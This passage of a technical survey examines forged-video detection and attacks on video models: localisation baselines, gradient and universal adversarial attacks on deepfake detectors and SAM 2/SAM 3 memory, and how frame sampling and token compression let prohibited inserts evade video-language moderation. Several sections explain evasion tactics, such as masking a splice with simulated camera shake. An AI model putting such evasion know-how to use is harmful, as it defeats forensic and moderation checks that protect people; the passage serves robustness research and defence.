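Umur and colleagues' test set is closer to the storeroom example. They took 100 authentic videos, gave frame 100 of each to a generator as its starting image, and spliced in the generated clip before the original footage resumed. The inserted clips average 156 frames, about six and a half seconds at the most common frame rate, and make up 29 per cent of all frames.

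Their supervised baseline uses DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They left DINOv3 unchanged and trained one linear layer on its features to tell real frames from fake ones, using other footage, AI-generated pictures and face swaps as training data. The unsupervised baseline needs no training. It detects jumps in the cosine distance between the DINOv3 features of neighbouring frames.

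In the table, precision is the share of flagged frames that were fake, recall is the share of fake frames that were flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, fixed threshold of 0.5 | 31.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Linear layer, threshold set for each video | 47.3 | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Linear layer, vote over 21 frames | 24.5 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
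| Distance between neighbouring frames | 83.0 | 53.6 | 65.2 |

Calling every frame fake would give a precision of 29 per cent and an F1 of 45, so the linear layer learned little that transferred to this footage. The threshold set for each video also has a flaw that better features could not repair. It equals the mean of the video's frame scores plus 1.5 standard deviations, and both include the forged frames. Suppose a perfect detector scores every forged frame 1 and every genuine frame 0, and a share p of the frames is forged. The threshold is then

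$$p+1.5\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which exceeds 1 once p passes 31 per cent. Beyond that point, even the perfect detector flags nothing. With an inserted clip of average length, this happens in any video shorter than about 506 frames, and some videos in the set have only about 300.

The distance method flags a jump when it is at least 0.01 and more than 1.5 standard deviations above the local mean. It then labels every frame between the first and last flagged frames as fake. It flagged nothing in 95 of the 100 original videos, but one sudden lighting change or camera jerk caused it to label 406 genuine frames as fake. In another video, it labeled 323 frames as fake when only 161 were forged.

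The construction of the set probably helps this method. Each generated clip starts from a real frame, so the transition into it can be smooth, but after several seconds of invented motion the video must return to the original scene, which is likely to produce a jump. The forgeries also all start at the same point. If they all last at least 125 frames, a rule that always marks frames 100 to 224 would reach an F1 of about 89 on the manipulated set. Systems trained on such data could learn where the forgeries usually occur instead of how to detect them.

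Umur and colleagues did not test localisers such as UniCaCLF or an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the distance rule could hide a jump by adding others around it. The local window contains 31 distances. If ten consecutive distances are equally large and the rest are near zero, each large one is only 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, and the method flags none of them. Ten frames of simulated camera shake might therefore hide the jump.

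### Compression, noise and blur

Video codecs, the programs that compress footage, discard fine detail and store many frames as changes from their neighbours. Traces of an edit are therefore stronger in some frames than in others, and compression can leave differences between genuine frames that a detector might mistake for editing.

*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) provides 6,815 fully generated videos in four compression versions for testing detectors. Under heavy compression, existing deepfake detectors often did worse than chance.

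Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *CAM-VFD*. Their detector passes 16 frames through three pretrained networks with fixed parameters. CLIP extracts appearance features, VideoMAE motion features and MiDaS depth features. The appearance features then serve as queries in two attention steps, one with motion features as keys and values and the other with depth features. The detector compares these features because a generated scene may look plausible while its motion or geometry contradicts its appearance.

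CAM-VFD was trained on videos from four generators and tested on videos from four others, plus genuine footage. Its average accuracy was 95.3 per cent. Elkhodary and colleagues then degraded the videos in two of the test subsets, named after the generators CogVideo and SVD, and compared CAM-VFD with DeMamba. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Condition | CAM-VFD, CogVideo | DeMamba, CogVideo | CAM-VFD, SVD | DeMamba, SVD |
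|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degradation | 99.7 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 84.3 |
| Heaviest compression | 91.6 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 90.8 | 82.4 | 85.7 | 73.5 |
| Strongest motion blur | 86.0 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 61.4 |

CAM-VFD lost about half as much accuracy as DeMamba under heavy compression. But genuine videos are a separate subset of the benchmark, so these figures appear to cover only generated videos. A detector that called every blurred video fake would score 100 per cent on a test of blurred generated videos. An examiner would also need to know how often CAM-VFD mistakes degraded genuine footage for fakes, which the robustness tests do not show.

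It is also unclear how much of the detector's accuracy comes from finding contradictions. Elkhodary and colleagues measured the distance between the appearance features and the outputs of the two attention steps, which averaged 0.242 for fake videos and 0.160 for real ones, with a spread of about 0.12 within each group. If both groups followed normal distributions, a threshold on this distance alone would classify only about 63 per cent of videos correctly, whereas the full detector reached 93.4 per cent on the same benchmark. The printed equations also average all motion features into one vector before the attention step. With a single key, the softmax weight is always 1, so attention could not select evidence, although the implementation may keep several vectors.

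### Why random noise is a weak test

Papers sometimes describe random damage as an attack. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026), for example, tests "robustness against attacks" with random masks, cut-out blocks, random crops and dropped frames. These tests help measure how well a detector handles damaged files, but the damage is not targeted at the detector's weaknesses.

Adversarial noise can move a detector's score much further than random noise of the same strength. Suppose that raising or lowering any pixel value by one step moves the score by the same small amount a, upwards for some values and downwards for others. If random noise changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour frame by one step, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is a times the square root of 150,528, or about 388a. An attacker who knows which way to change each value can move the score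 by 150,528a, about 388 times as far. Real detectors are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this for small changes.

The CAM-VFD results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On CogVideo, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 98.0 per cent, while a gradient attack limited to 8/255 lowered it to 77.7 per cent. The standard deviation is close to the attack limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

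### Gradient attacks on whole-video detectors

Elkhodary and colleagues used two white-box attacks against either the appearance branch alone or the full model. They tested only the CogVideo subset, where accuracy without an attack was 99.74 per cent. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that most increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller changes, 20 times in this test. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent.

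| Budget ε | FGSM, appearance branch | PGD, appearance branch | FGSM, full model | PGD, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 96.44 | – | 95.22 | – |
| 4/255 | 91.32 | 88.66 | 88.94 | 85.42 |
| 8/255 | 84.17 | 79.43 | 82.31 | 77.68 |

These accuracies are surprisingly high for a detector without adversarial training, a defence covered in a later section. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that five image detectors, including NPR, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP, failed completely under PGD at the same budget of 8/255. The paper proposes an alternative that can abstain when its confidence is too low.

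These results could mean either that CAM-VFD is harder to fool or that the attack was weak. Elkhodary and colleagues report no step size, no random restarts and no check that a much larger budget drives accuracy to zero. At 8/255, attacking the full model lowered accuracy by less than two points more than attacking the appearance branch. A preprocessing step may have blocked the gradients of the other branches. An adaptive attacker would check for this and replace that step with one that passes gradients.

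The researchers attribute the detector's resistance partly to its separate branches, since a perturbation of the appearance stream leaves the motion and depth streams unchanged. This separation exists only in the experiment, because a forger alters one video file and all three networks read the same frames. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations* found this weakness in detectors that combine appearance with optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves. Perturbing the colour frames was enough to compromise the motion branch, because the detector calculates the flow from those frames.

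The benchmark tests five families of detectors against FGSM, PGD, a universal perturbation and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. It matches the visible distortion across attacks. Detectors built on two-dimensional convolutions failed under every attack, and those with three-dimensional convolutions, which also span time, did little better. Vision transformers resisted all but the most aggressive attacks. This is the best evidence here that attention-based detectors can be comparatively robust, but the published abstract gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The abstract also gives no perturbation budgets and describes no attacks designed for individual detectors.

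In the same benchmark, fixed, pretrained encoders made the transformers' features more stable, but attackers can exploit encoders that are public. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows which vision transformer an image detector uses but not the layers trained on top of it. The attacker trains a substitute for those layers and runs PGD against the encoder and substitute together. This attack often succeeded about as well as one with full access to the detector, so keeping the final layers secret may offer little protection. CAM-VFD and the DINOv3 baseline both use fixed public encoders and would be worth testing against a similar attack.

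Some attacks also go beyond bounded pixel changes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) includes FPBA, which was designed to attack deepfake detectors through both pixels and spatial frequencies. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which attacks that altered a picture's latent representation, the compressed code from which a generator produces it, outperformed those that altered pixels directly. Examiners also cannot rely on compression to remove a perturbation. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues fooled deepfake detectors with perturbations that survived image and video codecs.

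### Attacks on temporal localisers

None of these studies attacked a temporal localiser such as UniCaCLF. Their results for whole-video detectors may also be too optimistic for short edits. In the benchmark, combining evidence over many frames improved robustness. Every frame of a fully generated video can contain evidence of forgery, so an attacker has to suppress it throughout. In the storeroom clip, the attacker only has to suppress it in frames 48 to 52 and at the two joins.

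UniCaCLF's activation step strengthens only moments with a negative similarity to the global context. An adaptive attacker could therefore perturb the forged frames until that similarity reached zero, and the step would leave them unchanged. The later classifier might still detect them, so the attacker would also have to optimise against its output.

The attacker could also leave the forgery detectable and perturb genuine frames until they looked forged, which would make the forged segment hard to pick out among the false alarms. With a forgery as short as the one in the storeroom clip, shifting a predicted boundary by a single frame would turn a correct prediction into a miss at the strictest threshold. A useful test would therefore report hidden segments, false alarms and boundary errors separately, and state whether the attacker could alter the whole video or only the forged frames.

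## Evidence lost in frame sampling and token compression

A video-language model may never receive the forged frames in a long video, because it usually reads only a sample of the frames. It then compresses the features it extracts from them, which can discard evidence of forgery even when the forged frames were sampled. The language model cannot attend to evidence lost at either step.

### From the full video to the model's input

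Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, write the whole process as two steps:

$$S=\pi(V,q), \qquad y=h(g(V_S),\,q).$$

A sampling rule π chooses a set S of K frames from the video V, sometimes using the question q. The encoder and connector, together written g, turn the chosen frames V_S into a compressed set of tokens. The language model h then combines these tokens with the question to produce the answer y, a step called fusion.

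Sampling rules fall into three groups:

- Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals, usually including the first and last.
- Sampling by dissimilarity starts with many frames and discards those that look much like others.
- Sampling by relevance scores each candidate frame against the question, often with a small vision-language model, and prefers the highest scores.

Many frame-selection rules balance relevance against coverage of the whole video. *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (2025) introduces one such rule, AKS. According to *One Ranking, Any Budget* (2026), AKS repeatedly divides the video into shorter time bins, and its choices range from the most relevant frames, wherever they fall, to nearly even coverage. *Adaptive Greedy Frame Selection for Long Video Understanding* (2026) changes the balance according to the type of question.

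The sampling rule affects which manipulations reach the model. If an attacker replaces frames 48 to 52 of the storeroom clip with a street scene, a dissimilarity rule will probably keep some of those frames, because nothing else in the clip looks like a street. The same rule may discard frames with a swapped face as near-duplicates of frame 47. If the forged frames show an empty doorway and the operator asks about a man at the door, a relevance rule will probably prefer the genuine frames that show him, and the operator then gets the right answer. But a forensic examiner who asks whether the clip is forged needs the forged frames to reach the model, and an ordinary-looking doorway may not score as relevant to the word "forged".

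Compression can then remove small details from the frames that remain. Suppose a model averages each two-by-two block of patches into one token. If one patch has the feature b and the other three have the feature a, the result is 0.75a + 0.25b, so only a quarter of the difference between a and b survives. A detail that fills a whole block survives intact, but a detail of the same size that straddles four blocks is diluted to a quarter of its strength in each token. A learned merging step can keep more if its training rewarded preserving such details.

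### How often evenly spaced frames miss a segment

Suppose a model takes K evenly spaced frames from a video of T seconds, including the first and last. The gap between them is

$$\Delta=\frac{T}{K-1}.$$

A segment at least as long as Δ always contributes a frame. A shorter segment, of length d, contributes at most one frame, with probability about d/Δ if its position is random. The table applies this to a one-second segment and 32 frames, the number Zhu and colleagues used.

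| Length of video | Gap between frames | Chance that the segment contributes a frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.65 seconds | Certain |
| 1 minute | 1.9 seconds | About 50% |
| 5 minutes | 9.7 seconds | About 10% |
| 1 hour | 116 seconds | Under 1% |

In the storeroom clip, a sample of 32 frames includes frames 49 and 52, both manipulated. A sample of eight consists of frames 1, 15, 29, 43, 58, 72, 86 and 100, so it includes no frames from the manipulated second.

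Sparse sampling protects the operator from most short manipulations by missing them entirely, but it makes the model more vulnerable to those it includes. If the eight frames were shifted so that one fell in the manipulated second, that second would make up 12.5 per cent of a plain average instead of 5 per cent. With a score advantage of s = 3, its attention weight would be 74 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the model processes all 100 frames.

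The percentages in the table assume that the segment's position is independent of the sampling times. Starting each sample at a new random offset would keep this true even if an attacker knew K. But repeating these samples is an inefficient way to find a segment. Ten such samples of 32 frames each would catch a one-second segment in a five-minute video about two thirds of the time, whereas 320 evenly spaced frames would always catch it because they would be only 0.94 seconds apart.

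### Asking models whether a video is tampered with

MVTamperBench tests whether video-language models detect a one-second edit. Agarwal and colleagues took 3,487 videos and edited one second in the middle of each in five different ways, producing 17,435 clips. They dropped the second, covered it with a black rectangle, turned it upside down, replaced it with a second of another video, or repeated it. They chose one second partly because some models' frame sampling could miss a shorter edit.

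Each of the 45 models had to answer a yes-or-no question that listed possible signs of tampering, such as blackouts and repeated frames. The test set paired each edited clip with its original, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667.

The models' overall F1 ranged from 0.001 to 0.879. Thirteen scored below 0.1, and 27 scored no higher than 0.667, the score for always answering "yes". Video-LLaVA and two Molmo models scored exactly 0.667 on every kind of edit, so they probably answered "yes" almost every time. Model size and score were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

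The high scores are also hard to interpret. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.875 on all five kinds of edit. Because the originals are the same in each comparison, it must have detected a missing second about as often as an upside-down one, even though removing a second leaves no manipulated frames in the video. In a separate test of eight models, moving the edit from the middle to a quarter or three quarters of the way through changed no score by more than 0.001. Such uniform results would be surprising if the models were detecting the edits themselves. The edited files may share some other difference from the originals, for instance if the editing software compressed them again. Saving the originals with the same software, without edits, would test this, but Agarwal and colleagues report no such control.

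Scores depended heavily on the wording of the question. When it mentioned only tampering, manipulation or inconsistency in general, the F1 score of the best model, VILA1.5-40B, fell from 0.879 to 0.458, and Aria's fell from 0.721 to 0.151. Instructions to check the video step by step helped little. Agarwal and colleagues say that the general wording led to frequent false alarms, but these can't explain Aria's result. Even if Aria had flagged every original clip as tampered, it would have caught only 16 per cent of the edited clips at that score. If it raised fewer false alarms, it must have caught even fewer edited clips.

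Longer edits were easier to detect. When edits lengthened from one to three seconds, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0.009 to 0.257 and VILA1.5-40B's from 0.879 to 0.901. This fits the coverage calculation, but a longer edit is also more visible within the sampled frames. InternVL2.5-8B's scores should be treated with some caution, because its score under the same conditions is 0.721 in the duration and wording tests but 0.875 in the main results.

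The 45 models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests on unedited footage suggest that newer models still have trouble with brief events. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions whose answers depend on a brief event. In a sample of 609 such events, 87.7 per cent lasted no more than a second. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and most open models scored below 25 per cent. The scoring was strict, since a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it under every tested order of the options.

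Sampling more frames improved some models. But in a subset that people checked, many errors remained even when the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer. Sampling therefore explains only some of the failures. The models also have to detect the event in the frames they receive and use it in their answer.

### Omission and suppression

Zhu and colleagues separate these two problems in their evaluation framework, DEFTEVAL. Let V′ be the manipulated video, S′ the frames that the model samples from it, and H the frames that contain the evidence. The two ways of losing the evidence are

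$$\text{omission: } S'\cap H=\varnothing, \qquad \text{suppression: } g(V'_{S'})\approx g(V_S).$$

Omission occurs when the sampled frames contain little or no evidence of the manipulation. In suppression, the frames contain the evidence, but encoding and compression make their tokens almost the same as those of the original video. Either failure can cause automated moderation systems to miss prohibited material inserted into an otherwise ordinary video.

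The study tested whether existing defences could recover the missing evidence. It covered all 825 combinations of five video-language models, eleven defences, five attacks and three kinds of prohibited content (sexual material, crime and violence), with 100 videos per combination. Three attacks worked mainly by omission and two by suppression. The defences were meant to clean the sampled frames, for example by removing noise or suspicious patches.

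Zhu and colleagues used only videos on which the undefended model had already failed, so the detection rate without a defence was necessarily zero. With a defence, the models detected the material in 4.9 per cent of omission cases and 3.0 per cent of suppression cases. The omission figure is above zero because some samples still included a few of the relevant frames.

The defence was tested only on videos where the models had already failed, so any change in the answers looks like an improvement, and the researchers go too far in attributing every detection above zero to the defence. If a tiny random change to the frames made a model switch its answer in 3 per cent of cases, the detection rate would be 3 per cent even though no manipulation had been removed. Testing such a harmless change would have been a useful control. The detection rate also does not count false alarms on ordinary videos,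 so a defence that made a model answer "yes" more often would score well. The study also counted a refusal to answer as a detection.

An analysis of variance shows how much of the difference between the 825 results each factor explains on its own.

| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Model | 25.4% |
| Kind of content | 9.4% |
| Attack | 7.9% |
| Defence | 3.1% |
| Combinations of factors and chance | 54.2% |

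The choice of model mattered about eight times as much as the choice of defence. Averaged over all other factors, LLaVA-Video-32B detected 8.2 per cent and VideoLLaMA3 7.9 per cent, while the other three models each detected at most 2.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of defence is inconsequential.

That is true on average, but the four factors taken separately explain less than half of the variance. With 100 videos per combination, chance would account for only about 8 per cent of the total variance, so most of the remaining unexplained variance probably comes from particular combinations of factors. For example, under one suppression attack, a defence that removes suspicious patches recovered 42 per cent of the sexual content for LLaVA-Video-32B and none for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO. A defence with a small average effect could therefore still matter for a particular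 system.

The models detected sexual content more often than crime or violence. A single frame is often enough to recognise sexual content, whereas violence may look like play unless the model follows the action over several frames.

### Why cleaning cannot restore missing frames

A defence d that cleans the sampled frames changes the model's answer to

$$y_d=h(g(d(V'_{S'})),\,q).$$

The frames outside S′ do not appear in this expression. In the storeroom example, the original and manipulated clips yield the same eight-frame sample. Any cleaning method would therefore produce the same frames from both, apart from any randomness in the method, and the model could not tell the clips apart. To recover the evidence, the system has to sample other frames from the video.

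The sampled frames can also be too far apart for defences that rely on motion. VideoPure, the only defence in the study designed for video, estimates how objects move between neighbouring frames and uses this to clean a clip. When 32 frames are sampled from a five-minute video, neighbouring frames are almost ten seconds apart, so the estimated movement may have little to do with the real movement. VideoPure had a detection rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with an average of 4.2 per cent for the ten image defences.

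Where the evidence does reach the defence, cleaning can weaken it further. Zhu and colleagues used a separate image encoder to measure how closely the frames matched a description of the prohibited content before and after cleaning. The match declined in all but two cases, by as much as 29.3 per cent. It improved by 1.3 per cent for one defence under omission and by 0.1 per cent for another under suppression. These defences target small perturbations or unusual patches, but the evidence here is ordinary image content, which cleaning can blur or replace along with the noise.

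### Testing the compression step

Suppression could happen in the encoder, during compression or in the language model. To find out whether compression was responsible, Zhu and colleagues removed or reduced it and repeated the suppression tests with two of the defences. For the LLaVA models, they kept every patch token instead of pooling them two by two. They gave ShareGPT4Video, which arranges all its frames in one large picture, a finer grid. The table gives the change in detection rate in percentage points.

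| Model | Crime | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-32B | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |

Overall detection rose from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent, and the two models that had performed best before gained the most. This is good evidence that compression discards some useful detail. But the models still missed 89 per cent of the cases, so compression can't be the only cause of the failures. The rest could come from the encoder, the language model or both.

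This test also has the selection problem, because it used videos on which the compressed model had failed, and a changed model might answer some of them differently by chance. Measuring false alarms on ordinary videos, with and without compression, would help to distinguish better perception from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

### Guaranteeing coverage

Zhu and colleagues propose four remedies: guaranteed coverage of the video, better preservation of local detail, a fusion step that does not neglect weak visual evidence, and a check that prompts the system to re-examine the video when it has probably missed something. They tested only the preservation of local detail, through the compression experiment.

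Coverage is the easiest to guarantee, because the gap between frames only has to be no longer than the shortest segment of interest. But shorter gaps require more tokens. According to Google, its Gemini models read one frame per second by default and use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution. The frames in an hour of video then take about 238,000 or 929,000 tokens. Guaranteeing a frame from every fifth of a second would take 18,000 frames an hour, or 1.19 million tokens even at the lower resolution, which exceeds the one-million-token context Google describes. Google warns that the default rate may miss rapid motion and lets developers set a different one. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of simple events, gave Gemini about one frame per second and Qwen two.

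Smarter selection uses fewer frames but gives a weaker guarantee. *MarKey* (2026) divides a video into ten-second clips and samples one reference frame per second from each. It then prefers frames that add coverage of this reference set, so no long stretch is missing from the comparison. An event that lasts half a second can still fall between the reference frames. Even a rule that takes one frame from every ten-second clip would catch a one-second segment only about a tenth of the time.

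A system could probably give up some relevance for wider coverage without losing much accuracy on ordinary questions. Removing the part of the *QCA* (2026) sampler that matches frames to the question lowered accuracy from 66.9 to 65.8 per cent on LongVideoBench and from 70.1 to 68.3 per cent on Video-MME, another test of video understanding. However, neither benchmark tests manipulated video.

Another approach, described by Doshi and Lučić (2026) in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, lets Gemini search a video and reload interesting moments at a higher frame rate. They report up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, up to 66 per cent lower costs and up to 7 per cent better accuracy than with a fixed frame rate. These are the company's own best-case figures, and none comes from a test on manipulated video.

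This mode could find a forged second that a fixed sample misses, but only if something directs the model to it. The model selects segments based on the question and the video and audio it has already processed, so an inconspicuous forgery may never prompt a closer look. Google recommends the fixed rate when a task needs precision across an entire short clip. An examiner could use a program that needs little compute to compare every pair of neighbouring frames and direct the model to sudden changes. Umur and colleagues' distance method does this kind of comparison, with the weaknesses described earlier.

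### Keeping local detail and using it

Removing the two-by-two pooling produces four times as many visual tokens and sixteen times as many comparisons among them. Zhu and colleagues do not report the added running time or memory. Overall detection improved by 6.2 percentage points, which seems too small a gain to justify the extra computation of removing compression everywhere. A system could combine the second and fourth remedies by reducing compression only for moments that another check has flagged.

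Balanced fusion has no measured gain yet. Zhu and colleagues argue that the language model gives too little weight to faint visual evidence, but they did not test fusion separately from the rest of the system. Raising the total attention on visual tokens would also have a limited effect. If these tokens receive 10 per cent of the attention and the relevant segment receives 5 per cent of that, the segment's share of total attention is 0.5 per cent. Doubling the attention on visual tokens raises this share to 1 per cent, but also doubles the shares of irrelevant and forged segments.

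A more direct way to improve the use of brief evidence is to train the model to notice short events, as in *VideoPerceiver* (2025). On traffic videos in which the accident lasted no more than three seconds, the larger version of the paper's model answered questions 17.8 percentage points more accurately than Qwen2.5-VL, which has the same base language model. Such training can help only when the sampled frames show the accident.

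## Corrupted memory in video object segmentation

Video object segmentation models base each outline partly on earlier ones, so a manipulated segment can cause errors in the genuine frames that follow.

### The memory bank of SAM 2 and SAM 3

Meta's SAM 2 extends the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in single images, to video. A user marks the object in one frame with a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a complete mask. In the storeroom clip, the operator might draw a box around the man in frame 31, and SAM 2 would outline him up to frame 70 without further prompts.

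*SAM2Long* (Ding, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model passes information from frame to frame. An image encoder turns each frame into features. A memory encoder combines these features with the object's mask and stores the result in the memory bank, along with a short vector that summarises the object. The bank keeps the entry from the prompted frame permanently. It also holds entries from up to N recent frames, and each new entry replaces the oldest of these.

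The model reads the bank by cross-attention, in which the queries come from the current frame and the keys and values from the stored entries. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, write this step as

$$A_i=\text{softmax}(F_iB^\top)\,B+F_i .$$

F_i stands for the features of the current frame and B for the stored entries. For each location in the frame, the model takes a weighted average of the stored features that resemble it and adds this to the location's own features. A location on the man's coat matches the coat in earlier frames, which the stored entries mark as part of the target. The resulting features, A_i, therefore stand out where the man is.

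A decoder turns A_i into three candidate masks and predicts each mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the object, which is like tIoU but compares areas instead of times. It also gives the frame an occlusion score, which is positive if the object seems to be visible. SAM 2 selects the mask with the highest predicted IoU, and the memory encoder writes it to the bank.

SAM 3 can also find objects from a written description. According to *SAM3Dual* (2026), an entry in a segmentation competition, SAM 3 still uses a memory to follow objects through video, and its results on long videos remain sensitive to how that memory is organised.

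### How a wrong mask becomes evidence

Like the Global Context Module, SAM 2 stores a wrong mask in its memory as if it were correct, because it has no ground-truth mask to check it against after the prompt.

Suppose the bank has room for six recent frames, and an attacker perturbs frames 48 to 52 so that SAM 2 outlines a shelf instead of the man. When the model reaches frame 53, which is genuine, the bank holds seven entries. Frames 31 and 47 mark the man as the target, and frames 48 to 52 mark the shelf. If attention weighted every entry equally, 71 per cent of the weight would go to entries that mark the shelf.

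The model might still outline the man from frame 53 onward, in which case correct entries would replace all the wrong ones by frame 59. But if it outlines the shelf, frame 53 enters the bank with a wrong mask in place of frame 47, and only the prompted frame still marks the man. By frame 59, six genuine frames with wrong masks have replaced all the manipulated ones. This is the self-renewing error described earlier, and deleting the manipulated frames would no longer correct it.

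The permanent entry favours the man throughout, so the model may recover. If the attacker manipulates frame 31 itself, however, the permanent entry is wrong and never leaves the memory bank.

Errors also build up without an attacker. Ding and colleagues found that SAM 2's accuracy gradually declined over the course of ordinary long videos.

### Disturbing the stored features

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on SAM also work on SAM 2. A universal perturbation called DarkSAM, with a budget of 10/255, cut SAM's average score by 98 per cent but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent.

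To find out why, they computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame alone and added it to all the later frames. Even at 32/255, it did not greatly reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stored prompt continued to guide the model, and that SAM 2's newer design and more varied training data made it harder to fool. Perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video hardly changed the outline, because the model could still use the clean frames in its memory. Perturbing the features of past frames instead made the outline in the current frame noticeably worse. They show these two results in example pictures, without scores.

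Zhou and colleagues' own attack, UAP-SAM2, is a universal perturbation with three objectives. It makes the decoder treat the object as background, moves each frame's features away from their original values, and makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike. The last objective targets the memory, since a stored frame is less useful if it no longer resembles the current one. As a perturbed video continued, its frames resembled their neighbours and the first frame less and less, which the researchers call an "avalanche effect". No version with an objective removed was stronger than the full attack.

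With point prompts and the smallest SAM 2 model, the UAP-SAM2 attack lowered the average IoU to 37.0 per cent on YouTube-VOS, 42.5 on DAVIS and 33.7 on MOSE. The best of seven older attacks lowered it to 42.6, 52.3 and 50.8. On unaltered footage, SAM 2 averaged more than 76 per cent. The test clips were only 15 frames long, too short to show how errors develop over a long video.

### A perturbation for both stages

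Shen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks target the wrong quantity. The model produces the visible mask by comparing a soft value at each location with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attack reduces the man's values to 0.4, while the doorway has values of 0.1. The visible mask is empty, but the memory encoder receives the soft values, which still show where the man is. The model may therefore find him again in later frames.

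Their attack, AUV, is also a universal perturbation, but it has separate objectives for the prompted frame and for later frames. In the prompted frame, it corrupts the permanent memory entry. Let E be the entry from the clean frame, E^∅ the entry that the clean frame would produce with an empty mask, and Ẽ the entry from the perturbed frame. With d for the mean squared difference between two entries, the attacker minimises

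$$L_{\text{init}}=d(\tilde E,E^{\varnothing})+e^{-10\,d(\tilde E,E)} .$$

The first term pulls the entry towards one that contains no object. The second penalizes resemblance to the correct entry. This penalty is 1 if the two entries are identical, and falls to 0.37 when they differ by 0.1 and to 0.007 when they differ by 0.5.

In later frames, the attacker minimises the variance of A_i across the picture so that the man's location no longer stands out. The decoder then cannot find him, and the failed result goes back into the bank. Shen and colleagues first optimise the perturbation for the prompted frame alone, then for both objectives together, because otherwise the second objective would have to work against a strong signal from the clean permanent entry.

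AUV and the older attacks were trained on SAM 3 with the same videos and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table gives J&F scores for objects marked with a mask, or close variants of J&F for YouTube-VOS and MOSEv2.

| Benchmark | Unaltered video | UAP-SAM2 | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS17 | 92.2 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| YouTube-VOS 2019 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 14.0 |
| MOSEv1 | 78.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| MOSEv2 | 60.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

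Part of AUV's advantage on DAVIS17 comes from the type of prompt. Zhou and colleagues designed UAP-SAM2 around points and boxes. With point prompts, UAP-SAM2 scored 23.9 and AUV scored 7.1. AUV depends less on the prompt because it targets the memory. For the same object, the memory entries produced from masks, points and boxes had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98, while the similarity of the decoder's features was as low as 0.61.

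AUV's effect also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. On DAVIS17 with mask prompts, it reduced the score to 12.3 at 8/255 and 18.1 at 6/255, but only to 55.6 at 4/255.

On MOSEv2, AUV's advantage over UAP-SAM2 is less than six points, and its effect varies erratically with the budget. AUV left a score of 21.0 at 4/255, 29.7 at 6/255 and 24.6 at 10/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack at 10/255 must leave a score of 21.0 or lower. The scoring may explain part of this, because objects in MOSEv2 often disappear from view. If an empty mask counts as correct in those frames, an attack that empties every mask still leaves the model some points.

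### Onset, persistence and a start in mid-video

An average score does not show when the model loses the object, so Shen and colleagues also measured the timing. They consider only frames in which the model does reasonably well without an attack, and count a frame as collapsed if the attack at least halves its score. Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame as a percentage of these frames, and coverage is the percentage that collapse. For an attack that starts at frame 20, they calculate coverage from that frame onwards. These are the results with mask prompts:

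| Measure | UAP-SAM2, DAVIS17 | AUV, DAVIS17 | UAP-SAM2, YouTube-VOS | AUV, YouTube-VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 52.5 | 5.5 | 50.9 | 8.6 |
| Coverage | 35.9 | 89.2 | 41.1 | 85.1 |
| Coverage from frame 20 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 47.4 | 84.6 |

If the man's 40 frames in the storeroom clip were typical, AUV would make the model lose him by about the second or third frame. The latency of UAP-SAM2 is harder to interpret, because a video with no collapsed frames counts as 100. An average of 52.5 could mean that the model typically fails halfway through a video, or that it fails 5 per cent of the way through half the videos and never fails in the rest.

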